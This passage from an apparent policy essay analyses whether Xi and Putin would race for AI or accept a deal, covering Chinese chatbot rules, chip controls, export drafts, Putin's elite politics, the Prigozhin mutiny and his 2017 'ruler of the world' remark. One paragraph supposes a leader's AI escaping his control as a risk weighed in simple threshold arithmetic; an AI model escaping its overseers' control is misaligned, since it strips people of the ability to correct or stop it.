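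The government has been willing to give up some AI products to keep control. In April 2026 the internet regulator issued rules, effective July 15, on chatbots that imitate human personalities and offer continuing emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, switched off their customized agents before the deadline, and users lost access to old conversations. The rules are better evidence than a speech because they made Chinese companies lose a popular product. But the regulator was worried about people's attachment to chatbots, so the case is weak evidence of whether Beijing would stop a lab from training a more powerful model.

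### Money and chips

American companies spend far more on computing. Kyle Chan of Brookings reported in March 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. By October, Fortune's figures for the four companies' total capital spending added up to as much as $740 billion.

Comparable Chinese figures are scarce and older. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China's AI capital spending would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) that year, with more than half coming from the government. The four American companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, four to five times that estimate for all of China. The comparison is rough because the American total includes some warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and building is cheaper in China. Even so, a country determined to dominate at any cost would probably be spending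 more.

Chips are part of the reason China doesn't lead in AI. China can't buy the best American chips freely, and its own factories can't yet make replacements. Reuters partly credited American chip controls with keeping Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies keep finding ways around the controls (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

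One way around US chip export controls was to rent American chips in data centers outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule in effect since November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times, the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

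American companies are also trying to stop Chinese labs from distilling their models. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that this copying can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese labs publish innovations of their own, which American researchers recognize. If Chan is right, the American restrictions will slow China without stopping it.

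The chip limits have two opposite effects on Xi. They lower his chance of winning a race, which should make him more willing to settle. But they also remind him that Washington can cut off a supply whenever it likes, so he may doubt that any share it offers is secure. Suppose the ruler with a private prize of 1 trusted an even split so little that he valued it at 30. He would then race if he had a 0.4 chance of winning. If the limits cut that chance to 0.2, he would settle despite his distrust, so on these numbers the loss of computing matters more than the loss of trust.

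Because of the limits, Xi can also ask the United States for access to chips. This is one of the few benefits it could offer him quickly, and he could present it at home as a victory.

### Open models and the October export rules

China's leading labs release many of their best models with open weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at the Shanghai conference and called it the largest open model in the world. Schaefer argued in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of such models gives China a rare opportunity to make the rest of the world depend on its technology. She said this opportunity may not last, because training is getting so expensive that companies will want to charge for their models, and because the models are becoming dangerous enough that the government may not want everyone to have them.

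Open release is weak evidence that China wants to share, because a country that is behind gives up relatively little by publishing its models when the leader already has better ones. It would be strong evidence only if a Chinese lab were ahead and published anyway. The early signs are not encouraging, since AsiaOne relayed a July report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

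On October 16 the commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft distinguishes between using a Chinese model and obtaining the technology behind it. Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company might need permission to install one on servers abroad. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and technology already public would be exempt.

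The strictest category of China's export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the party-run Global Times. It would also ban exports of AI agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work. A second category, which would require export licenses, includes design methods for some advanced AI chips.

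The public could comment until November 15, but companies had to register certain transfers abroad from the day the draft appeared. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and the AI company MiniMax had completed registration within a week. This suggests the government did not mean to shut down open releases, at least not yet.

These draft rules are in tension with Xi's complaint in July about stretching national security. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, defended them to Global Times on the grounds that the United States, the European Union and Japan also control technology exports. They do, but American officials defend their own controls the same way. The draft is fairly narrow, though, and no country would want to sell the AI agents that run its air defenses.

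The rules are consistent with either racing for dominance or settling for a secure share. A ruler would guard his best technology in the first case, and also in the second if he didn't trust his neighbors. The rules do show that Xi's government wants the power to restrict access to China's best technology later.

### Military AI

None of Xi's four recommendations in Shanghai mentioned military AI, although that is where human control would matter most to other countries. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and it wants AI to help with surveillance, targeting, planning and drones. Outsiders can't tell how well these systems work. The army has had few chances to test them in combat, and the purges have removed many of the officers who bought its equipment.

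China and the United States have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but Xi probably gave up very little by making it. He purged his own high command for failing to defer to him, so he was never likely to let a computer launch his missiles.

Other military uses may tempt Xi more. For example, a planning system could give him a second opinion on what his generals tell him, and he wouldn't need the world's best AI for that.

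### Whether Beijing is racing toward general AI

Analysts disagree about what China is competing for. American labs talk openly about building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then systems far beyond human ability. If Xi has the same goal, AI Plus is secondary to it, but if he doesn't, the Americans racing to get there before him are competing only with each other.

Chan thinks China's AI companies mostly have different aims. They want world-class models too, but they talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. In a February 2026 newsletter, which Personal Learnings reposted, Chan noted that the 2017 plan mentioned AGI once in passing and that AI Plus did not mention it directly.

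An essay in American Affairs suggests that Beijing may have sincerely bet that whoever uses AI most widely will win, rather than settled for second best because it lacks chips, as some people say. On this view, Americans keep judging the contest by their own measures, such as benchmark scores and the size of data centers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether there is a finish line that gives the first country across it a permanent advantage, and warns that a strategy built on this idea could do more harm than the threat it is meant to meet.

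Matthew Johnson argues the opposite in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025), writing that AGI is a top priority within an increasingly centralized planning system. In Johnson's view, success would close the gap with American companies and tie the resulting models to the party's rule. One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry.

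Other evidence supports Johnson. In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to take the development of "general AI" seriously. According to Agent Phenomenology, a website that follows AI agents, the new Five-Year Plan calls for exploring "development pathways toward general artificial intelligence". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that DeepSeek is one of several Chinese companies pursuing AGI. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes a system that acts in the physical world, learns from the results and modifies itself.

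Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task. An official who writes it into a plan may mean a machine that can do any human job, or just a chatbot like DeepSeek's current models. How often the phrase appears is therefore weaker evidence of China's aims than either side hopes.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but argues that the contrast hides harder questions, such as how well each can spread AI through its economy. The two aims also overlap a good deal. A better model makes AI Plus more useful, and AI Plus customers help pay for the next model. Companies can also want a more capable model without having a theory of AGI. AsiaOne reported that Chinese companies set out to build their own versions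 of Anthropic's Mythos after it showed how good AI could be at hacking.

How China allocates money and chips seems a better guide to Xi's aims than the terms he uses. In 2025 he invoked the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", the party's term for concentrating the country's resources on a single goal, as Mao did to build the atomic bomb. But there is no public sign that he has pooled the country's scarce chips and best researchers in one program to build AGI. They remain spread among competing companies, several of which put much of their effort into shopping and office software. A secret program is possible, but it would have to be small or very well hidden, because moving that many chips and people would attract attention.

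Present evidence suggests that China is trying hard to stay near the frontier of AI, and even harder to use the AI it already has. Xi would surely like to lead, but there is little sign that he is taking large risks to do so. That could change quickly if he came to believe that AGI was close and that the United States would use it against him.

### What Xi believes about advanced AI

Very little is known about Xi's private opinion of AI. Officials draft his speeches, and foreigners see only summaries of what he tells the Politburo. In Shanghai he compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said it should be a "trusted tool for humanity". If he thinks of AI in these terms, he expects it to transform the economy, but probably not to replace the people in charge.

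Xi may expect too much of AI. An editor's note introducing Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "messianic". The state of China's economy gives him an obvious reason to want to believe that. A ruler with such hopes would be reluctant to accept a deal that slowed useful AI, but might not mind one that covered only the most extreme systems.

Xi's worries about safety seem to have grown as Chinese models have improved. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, if at all. When their own models were far behind, they saw dangerous models as somebody else's problem. Lu acknowledges that the change may be opportunistic, because a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to share its audience's concerns. China still places only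 modest requirements on the most powerful models themselves.

A ruler who prizes control might avoid building anything he may not be able to control. The threshold formula gives some idea of how much this could matter. The ruler with a private prize of 1 and no elites to fear races if his chance of winning is above 0.50. If winning came with a one-in-five chance that his AI would escape his control, and escape were as bad for him as losing, he would need a chance of winning of about 0.63. If the risk of escape were one in two, he wouldn't race even if he were certain to win.

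This fear would restrain Xi only if staying out of the race reduced the danger, which it wouldn't if the Americans built such a system anyway. He is therefore more likely to accept an agreement that binds both sides than to hold back on his own.

The example assumes that Xi knows the risk. He may instead suppose that he can control AI the way he is used to controlling other things, by issuing rules and replacing the people who break them. Schaefer expects more testing of Chinese models before release, which would help. But somebody would still have to tell Xi that the country's best model had failed its tests, a year or two after he told the Politburo to win.

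## How Putin rules and what Russia's elites can do about it

Xi can rely on a party of about 100 million members to pass down his orders, but Putin has no party like it. United Russia holds most of the seats in parliament, but it owes its success to him, he doesn't lead it, and it has no committee that could vote to replace him. The Chinese Communist Party outlived Mao and could outlive Xi. Russia's officials and business owners have no comparable organization to protect their jobs and property once Putin goes, so they have a reason to keep him even when they dislike what he does.

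Russia's parliament can legally remove a president for treason or another grave crime if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it and the country's two highest courts agree. In practice, parliament does what Putin wants. He approved a government reshuffle on October 19, 2026, a few weeks after an election gave United Russia its largest majority ever, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Approves Major Government Cabinet Reshuffle* (2026). Two days later the lower house, the State Duma, accepted every nominee (Meduza's *Russian lawmakers approve four new deputy prime ministers and a transport minister* (2026)).

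Term limits used to be another legal constraint. The constitution allowed only two terms in a row, which is why Putin spent 2008 to 2012 as prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev was president. Amendments in 2020 reduced the limit to two terms in a lifetime but did not count the terms Putin had already served. He won again in 2024 and can legally stay until 2036, when he will be 83. As in China in 2018, the amendments left officials without a date around which to plan for a successor.

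### How he controls officials and owners

Putin has filled the top of the state with people he has known for decades. Petrov (2026) points out in *There's a New Generation Rising in the Kremlin* that most of them are within five years of Putin's age, 74, and are becoming less effective. The system has no way of renewing its leadership, so Putin has to bring in new people himself. In 2016 and 2017 he sent former bodyguards and federal officials to govern regions, and some who did well, such as Alexei Dyumin, later got senior jobs in Moscow. These younger men owe their careers to Putin as completely as his old friends do.

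Several groups compete below Putin. The siloviki, officials from the security services and armed forces, are the most powerful. Technocrats run the budget and the central bank, and old associates of Putin have long run state companies such as the oil producer Rosneft and the arms maker Rostec. The groups need him to settle their disputes, and any group that moved against him would have to worry about how the others would react.

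The security services also compete with one another. The largest, the Federal Security Service (FSB), spies abroad, hunts for traitors inside the army, commands special forces and advises the president, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. Researchers at King's College London add that no single authority coordinates Russian intelligence, and that an agency chief's personal relations with Putin seem to affect what reaches him. This arrangement makes it hard for Putin to get balanced advice, but it protects him well against a coup, because a general who plots one has to assume that somebody from the FSB is listening.

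Business owners depend on Putin too. In 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, and most of his oil company ended up with Rosneft. After the banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he had to sell his stake in the bank he founded for what he said was about 3 percent of its value.

Since the invasion, Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the state considers false information about the army. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024. The Washington think tank CEPA argues that loyalty now depends as much on chances to get rich as on fear. It also notes that the same agencies handle repression at home and sabotage abroad.

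### The decision to invade Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the biggest risk of Putin's career, so it is a good test of whether anyone could have stopped him.

On February 21, 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Putin held a televised meeting of the Security Council, which brings together Russia's most senior ministers and security officials. He asked them whether Russia should recognize two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. According to the transcript, the Kremlin's *Security Council meeting* (2022), he told them, "I did not discuss anything with anyone in advance." When Dmitry Kozak, who handled the negotiations over the regions, tried to bring up annexing them, Putin told him to keep to the negotiations.

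Nikolai Patrushev, the council's secretary, came closest to dissent when he suggested giving Washington two or three more days to restrain Ukraine. Prime Minister Mishustin and Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, both leaned toward this. Putin ordered Naryshkin to "speak plainly", and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed making the regions part of Russia, although that was not the question. Putin corrected him and told him to sit down. At the end Putin asked for other points of view, and nobody offered one.

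In *The Personal Politics of Putin's Security Council Meeting*, Galeotti (2022) called the council an echo chamber and thought Putin had obviously already made up his mind. The meeting was partly staged. Putin described it as unrehearsed, yet Mishustin mentioned that ministries had been preparing for months for the consequences of recognition. But as far as the transcript shows, officials were not preparing for a full invasion. Naryshkin even dismissed talk of one as an invention of the US State Department.

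The Financial Times later reconstructed what happened from the accounts of people who know Putin. According to Pohorilov's (2023) summary, *All gone horribly wrong*, the Kremlin's senior leadership learned of the invasion from television that morning. An oligarch asked Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov how Putin could have planned something so large with so few people. Lavrov replied that Putin's three advisers were Ivan the Terrible, Peter the Great and Catherine the Great.

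A few people did know. According to a report by the British defense institute RUSI, summarized in Ukrainska Pravda's *British analysts explain why Russian secret services failed* (2023), the FSB received orders in July 2021 to plan the occupation of Ukraine. The small group of planners expected to repeat the nearly bloodless seizure of Crimea in 2014. Putin had spent the first few months of the pandemic at a lakeside residence with Yuri Kovalchuk, a banker who encouraged his sense of historic mission. So the people closest to the decision tended to favor it, and the officials who would have to deal with its consequences were left out of it.

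The information they gave him was badly wrong. Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and family friend, insisted that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. Russian spies claimed to have a network of agents in Ukraine who would rise up to help. RUSI's researchers, quoted in its *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023), found a systemic habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors. In an article hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a special forces officer said his orders were to take Mariupol in three days and Kyiv in five.

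It is harder to say whether bad intelligence caused the decision or Putin's wishes caused the bad intelligence. *The autocrat's intelligence paradox* (Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld, 2023) holds Putin responsible because he built a system that could not give him a dispassionate assessment. An opinion article in Kyiv Post names Naryshkin as one of the few advisers who contradicted the FSB. If that's right, Naryshkin, the intelligence chief whom Putin humiliated on television, had a better assessment than the FSB.

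Putin did not severely punish the people who misled him. The Conversation reported that Sergei Beseda, who ran the FSB's foreign intelligence branch, and his deputy were put under house arrest in March 2022. But three years later Beseda was representing Russia in talks with the Americans. The Cipher Brief had predicted that the intelligence services would escape serious consequences because Putin relies on them to keep him in power.

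Elites did not punish Putin for the war either. Anatoly Chubais, a Kremlin envoy and veteran economic reformer, quit and left the country, but no minister resigned in protest. Some officials who opposed the war tried to persuade Putin to end it by describing what sanctions would do to the economy. He told them he had already taken that into account.

This suggests that elites do little to punish Putin for a costly mistake. He has stayed in office through nearly five years of war, with enormous casualties and the loss of most of Russia's trade with the West. Still, elites haven't had to decide how to respond to a clear defeat, because he has never admitted one. He may be continuing the war partly to avoid finding out what they would do, much as Germany's leaders did in 1917.

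### Prigozhin's mutiny

The only armed challenge to Putin came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a man he had made rich. Prigozhin started as a caterer to the Kremlin and went on to run Wagner, a state-funded mercenary company that fought in some of the worst battles in Ukraine. He spent the first half of 2023 accusing Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. In June the defense ministry, with Putin's support, ordered all mercenary groups to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of Wagner.

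On June 23, 2023, Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accused the military of shelling a Wagner camp and announced a "march for justice". By the next morning his men had occupied, without a fight, the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which the army ran much of the war in Ukraine. Another column drove north toward Moscow and shot down several helicopters and a command plane, killing at least ten airmen.

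Putin went on television, called the mutiny treason and promised to punish it. That evening, with the column roughly 200 kilometers from Moscow, Prigozhin turned it around. Under a deal that Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said he had brokered, prosecutors dropped the charges and Prigozhin was to move to Belarus. Five days after the mutiny, Putin received him and his commanders in the Kremlin for three hours.

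On August 23, two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin's plane crashed north of Moscow, killing all ten people on board. US officials thought an explosion on the plane had probably caused the crash. The Kremlin denied any involvement.

Most of the security forces neither joined Prigozhin nor tried very hard to stop him. An example with invented numbers may help to explain why. Suppose a commander can join a mutiny, defend the ruler or stand aside:

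| | Mutiny succeeds | Mutiny fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins it | 10 | −90 |
| He stands aside | 5 | 0 |
| He defends the ruler | −45 | 5 |

If the mutiny succeeds with probability *q*, joining beats standing aside only if 10*q* − 90(1 − *q*) > 5*q*, which requires *q* to be above about 0.95. Defending the ruler beats standing aside only if 5(1 − *q*) − 45*q* > 5*q*, which requires *q* to be below about 0.09. Between those two values, the commander does best by standing aside.

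It is therefore very hard to start a plot against Putin, because its first members have to act when the odds are worst. But if one got going, he could not count on many people to fight for him. Putin seems to have noticed this weakness, since the authorities soon allowed the National Guard, which answers directly to him, to have heavy weapons.

The mutiny also came from people who wanted to fight the war harder, although Prigozhin said on its eve that the official reasons for the invasion were lies. Afterward Putin moved against other such critics. Police arrested Igor Girkin, a nationalist who had led fighters in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and had called Putin a coward, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison. General Sergei Surovikin, whom Wagner's men admired, lost command of the air force.

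Shoigu kept his job for another eleven months. Putin would not dismiss him while Prigozhin was demanding it, but did so in the end.

### Russia's elites in late 2026

The state has been seizing property from Russian owners on a very large scale. The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026) cited a Moscow law firm, Nektorov, Saveliev & Partners, which counted 1.1 trillion rubles of assets seized in anti-corruption cases in 2025. The firm counted 980 billion for January to August 2026, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported. At that rate, the 2026 total would be almost 1.5 trillion.

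One man's case heavily affects the rate, though. In June the interior ministry announced that the state had taken assets worth 550 billion rubles ($7.6 billion) linked to Vadim Moshkovich, a jailed agricultural billionaire. This was apparently the largest seizure of the current wave (The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026)). Prosecutors had accused him of running a business while holding public office.

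Open loyalty to Putin no longer protects business owners from having their assets seized, according to a November 28 Wall Street Journal report summarized in NV's *No one is safe*. The Ukrainian site iPress, in its own summary of the report, gave an estimate that more than 90 percent of the seized assets go to state corporations or old friends of Putin. In July the prosecutor general had dismissed the official who led the seizures, according to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026). Business owners who thought this meant a change of policy were soon proved wrong.

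Russia has been jailing defense officials. Police arrested Timur Ivanov, one of Shoigu's deputies, a few weeks before Putin moved Shoigu from the defense ministry to the Security Council in May 2024. In July 2026 a judge refused to let Ivanov leave prison to fight in Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *Moscow Court Rejects Jailed Former Deputy Defense Minister’s Bid to Fight* (2026)). A court sentenced the ministry's former head of personnel to 12 years in September, according to Meduza's *Russian General Yuri Kuznetsov sentenced to 12 years in bribery case* (2026).

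Ruslan Tsalikov, who had followed Shoigu through three jobs, received a 10-year sentence for corruption on November 19, though prosecutors had asked for 18 years (Meduza's *Russia’s former deputy defense minister gets 10 years for corruption* (2026)). Six days later, a military court ordered the arrest of Yuri Grekhov, who was responsible for arming the air force, on a bribery charge (Meduza's *Deputy commander of Russia’s Aerospace Forces arrested on bribery charges* (2026)).

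Xi has removed most of the generals who command his forces, while the best-known Russian defendants mostly handled contracts, weapons or personnel. The man who had protected several of them got another post. The prosecutions probably leave Russia's army better able to function than China's, but they show every patron that he could be next. They also strengthen the FSB. UNITED24 Media's *What Happens When Putin’s Inner Circle Becomes Too Powerful?* describes the agency's growing influence, although the outlet is run by the Ukrainian government and has an interest in portraying the Kremlin as divided.

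Money is getting tighter. According to Petrov, most observers think the October reshuffle was meant to give the Kremlin a free hand in paying for the war. It sharply weakened Mishustin, who under the constitution would become acting president if Putin died, and made Finance Minister Anton Siluanov a deputy prime minister as well. Petrov accepts this explanation but thinks the generational change matters more. In *A War Without Beneficiaries*, Inozemtsev argues that the war has not yet wrecked the economy, but that nobody has truly benefited from it.

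Ordinary Russians seem to be losing patience. Carnegie Endowment's *Deceived, Abandoned, Terrorized* (2026) finds in Russians' letters about the war that faith in the state is crumbling because it breaks its most basic promises, not because the writers sympathize with Ukraine. People who write such letters usually have a grievance, so they may not be typical. Russian Election Monitor's *Resilience without renewal* (2026) also finds signs of a crisis in the discontent around September's election, but describes the regime as highly resilient. The record majority in that election is a poor measure of support for Putin, because most leading politicians of Yabloko, the only openly antiwar party, were in prison or barred from running.

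There are also rumors about people much closer to Putin. In August, *Rusijos elitas praranda kantrybę* (2026), an article on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, relayed a claim that German Gref had demanded an end to the war. Gref runs the state bank Sberbank and with it much of Russia's AI development. He supposedly accused the Kremlin of ruining the economy on purpose to avoid a humiliating peace. This is hearsay, but if it is true, the war continued even after one of the best-connected men in Russia demanded that it end.

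### Whether elites can restrain him

Many observers think Russia's elites are captive. In the second week of the war, The Christian Science Monitor's *No consultation* (2022) described a policy elite that felt blindsided and a government with no effective counterweight to Putin. Events since mostly support that description. If Inozemtsev is right that the war has no real beneficiaries, it has continued for years against the interests of nearly everyone who might have stopped it. Sanctions have helped Putin, because an oligarch who can't safely move to London or the south of France has less to gain by breaking with him.

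But some of what Putin does looks like a response to pressure. He eventually removed Shoigu, whom much of the army disliked. His call-up of reservists in September 2022 drove hundreds of thousands of men to flee abroad, and he then went back to paying volunteers. He needs the siloviki and the technocrats to do their jobs, so he sometimes has to consider what some of them want.

However, a ruler who balances factions isn't necessarily listening to them, since he may promote one group just to weaken another. Clearer evidence of elite influence would be a decision that Putin cared about and elites made him change, but it is hard to find one. He has been flexible about who runs the war and how to pay for it, but hardly at all about whether to fight it. He could be flexible or unyielding about limits on AI, depending on how much he cares about the technology.

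Some people worry less about weak elites than about hawkish ones, who might punish Putin for making concessions. Hawks are certainly vocal. Yabloko has failed to win even 2 percent in recent elections, yet when the Kremlin let it register in August 2026, the leaders of two pro-war parties demanded its removal (Shein (2026), in *War eating away at Russia’s economy*). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the one man who marched on Moscow, had spent months complaining that the army was too timid and incompetent.

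But Putin has retreated before and survived. His army withdrew from around Kyiv in the spring of 2022. That November it abandoned Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured, six weeks after Putin declared the city part of Russia forever. Some nationalists were furious, but Prigozhin praised the general who recommended the withdrawal. Hawks seem able to accept a retreat if they think it will help Russia fight. Since 2023, the fates of Prigozhin and Girkin may also have deterred them from challenging Putin.

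The hawks' power is therefore easy to exaggerate, and Putin has a reason to exaggerate it. He may get a better deal in negotiations if he can say that his generals would never accept the one on offer.

### What losing or conceding on AI would cost Putin

Putin would probably face little penalty at home for losing an AI contest (a low *D*). Elites have not removed him over a war that has deprived them of their foreign houses, their Western business and in some cases their companies. Few of them expect Russia to lead in AI, so they would hardly be shocked if it didn't. The penalty would be larger if he had taken scarce money from the army or from his friends to pay for the attempt.

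How much Putin would lose by conceding (*S*) depends on what he concedes. A limit on training the largest models would affect the Americans and Chinese far more than Russia, which has no such models to give up, and Putin could present it at home as a restraint on Washington. He would lose more by accepting a limit on military AI while Russian soldiers are dying in a drone war, because officers would see it as a threat to their men and hawks would have a cause that many Russians understood. Foreign inspectors in Russian data centers would alarm the FSB.

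Even a small risk of overthrow by elites could decide whether a ruler races or accepts a deal. Suppose the ruler with a private prize of 1 has a one-in-twenty chance of winning a race and is offered 20 out of 100, while the winner of a race still gets 90 and the loser 10. As with Xi, losing power counts as a loss of 50 points. If losing the race would add one percentage point to his chance of overthrow, *D* is 0.5. The threshold formula then gives (ln 2 + 0.5) / (ln 9 + 1.5), so he needs a chance of winning of about 0.32 before he will race, and he accepts the deal. But if accepting it would add slightly more than two percentage points to his chance of overthrow, he refuses, even though he has a 95% chance of losing the race.

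Nobody, including Putin, can measure his chance of being overthrown to within two percentage points. He may well overestimate it. He is likely to take small risks seriously after seeing a mercenary column drive most of the way to Moscow, and the FSB has no reason to reassure him.

The war can raise both penalties. *D* rises if Ukraine's drones become so much better that Russia loses ground because of its weakness in AI, since a defeat at the front is much harder to hide than a poor chatbot. *S* rises for anything that involves weapons. The war also spends money that Putin might have used to compensate people who disliked his choice, and there are a limited number of companies he can seize from one businessman to reward another.

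How the war ends may matter more than its present course. If Putin could call the result a victory, he would have room to accept limits on AI that his generals disliked. If most of the elite saw it as a defeat, a second concession soon afterward could persuade them to act against him.

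## Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world

How much Putin would demand in a deal on AI depends on how valuable he thinks the technology is, and his best-known remark about it suggests he values it very highly. On September 1, 2017, he told Russian schoolchildren: «Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере, будет властелином мира». The usual English version is "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vlastelin*, which Russians know from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*, is a grander word than "ruler", closer to "lord" or "master".

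### The lesson in Yaroslavl

On September 1, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin attended a careers event for talented pupils in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. According to RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017), the employers there included the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research center. Putin led a "national open lesson", which the Kremlin expected more than a million children to watch online. The lesson included videos about telemedicine, nuclear icebreakers and a launch site for heavy rockets.

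Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI. He told the pupils that Russia had lasted more than 1,000 years but now faced countries with larger populations and better technology, and that it needed big advances to keep its sovereignty. He was careful to call these countries competitors, not enemies. He made the remark about AI separately, while talking with the pupils. He was advising teenagers on what to do with their lives, and people giving careers advice tend to describe a field as the future.

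Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) also quotes him calling AI the future of all humankind, with enormous opportunities and threats that are hard to predict. Putin added that a monopoly would be very undesirable. In the version that GantNews carried, he wanted to keep the technology out of any single "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already did with nuclear technology.

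The nuclear comparison is more informative than the promise, because Russia shares nuclear technology mostly by selling it. Rosatom builds power stations abroad, often with Russian state loans, and supplies their fuel for years afterward. Russia gains income and influence by providing electricity, but it doesn't hand over its weapons designs. If Putin meant the comparison literally, a Russia that led in AI would have let foreigners use its products without obtaining the technology behind them, somewhat as China's draft export rules do.

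He also predicted, in remarks quoted by SBS News, that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have no choice but to surrender. He was about half right, since cheap drones now dominate the fighting in Ukraine, but both armies carry on despite losing them in huge numbers.

### How the short version spread

Three days after the lesson, Meyer pointed out that some excitable outlets had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world. But his own headline used only the sentence about ruling the world, as did the headline of EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*. The EWDN article went on to describe a plan that Russia's defense ministry had announced that April, which called for the army to have robotic units by 2025 that could fight and kill without a human operator. Presenting the two together makes a remark from a careers lesson sound like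 a military program. The 2025 deadline has now passed, and people still pilot most of the drones in the war.

Elon Musk wrote in response that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The US Congressional Research Service quoted Putin's claim in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* as a public announcement that Russia intended to pursue AI, but left out his remarks about monopoly and his promise to share the technology.

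The short version is useful to anyone who wants their government to spend more on AI, which may be why it has lasted. It could also do some harm, because Americans who know only that version have heard something more aggressive than what Putin said. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment, aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader made compromise less attractive.

Putin's full remarks don't prove that he was harmless, though. His promise to share committed him to nothing, and it applied only if Russia came to lead, which nobody expected. A leader who wanted a monopoly for himself would also call other people's monopolies undesirable.

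### How the claim changed after 2017

Putin returned to the claim in May 2019, at a meeting in Moscow on developing AI. This time he said that anyone who secured a *monopoly* in AI would become ruler of the world. This claim is more cautious because a monopolist has no rivals, while a leader may be only a few months ahead of rivals that can still build good models of their own.

On October 10, 2019, Putin signed decree number 490, which contained Russia's first national AI strategy, running to 2030. Its goals included public welfare, national security, and a competitive economy with a leading position in the world in AI. Lecture slides by Elena Bryzgalina of Moscow State University quote a passage on using AI to improve health care, education and public services, which are aims unrelated to ruling the world.

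After the invasion of Ukraine, Putin talked more about dependence on foreign AI, usually at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the state bank Sberbank. In 2023 he complained there that Western models ignored Russian culture, and said a foreign monopoly in Russia would be unacceptable. In 2024 he said he wanted Russia to take part on equal terms in the global race to build "strong" AI, and promised to work with other members of the BRICS group of emerging economies. In 2025 he called for a national task force on AI and said that Russia must not rely on foreign models. Taking part on equal terms is a much more modest aim than ruling the world, but still ambitious for Russia.

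Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the government added Putin's latest comments on AI to a patriotic lesson for grades 8 to 11 in the middle of a semester, which it had never done for a speech before. Pupils were to study his statements that nobody can ban AI and that Russia needs its own sovereign AI. Teachers could also show a video of Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute and whose brother Yuri is the banker who spent the early pandemic with Putin. In the video, Mikhail explained how much energy AI uses and said that all wars are over resources.

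### What he said in November 2026

Putin spoke at AI Journey again on November 26, 2026. He goes every year, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026), and this time he brought Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan. Russian outlets disagreed about whether he had repeated or revised his old claim. Infox, a news site, reported that he again warned that the countries that lead in AI will become rulers of the world. According to RBC, a business news outlet, he used to say that a monopoly in AI would make its holder ruler of the world, but now said that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority, because people and autonomous systems have to work together.

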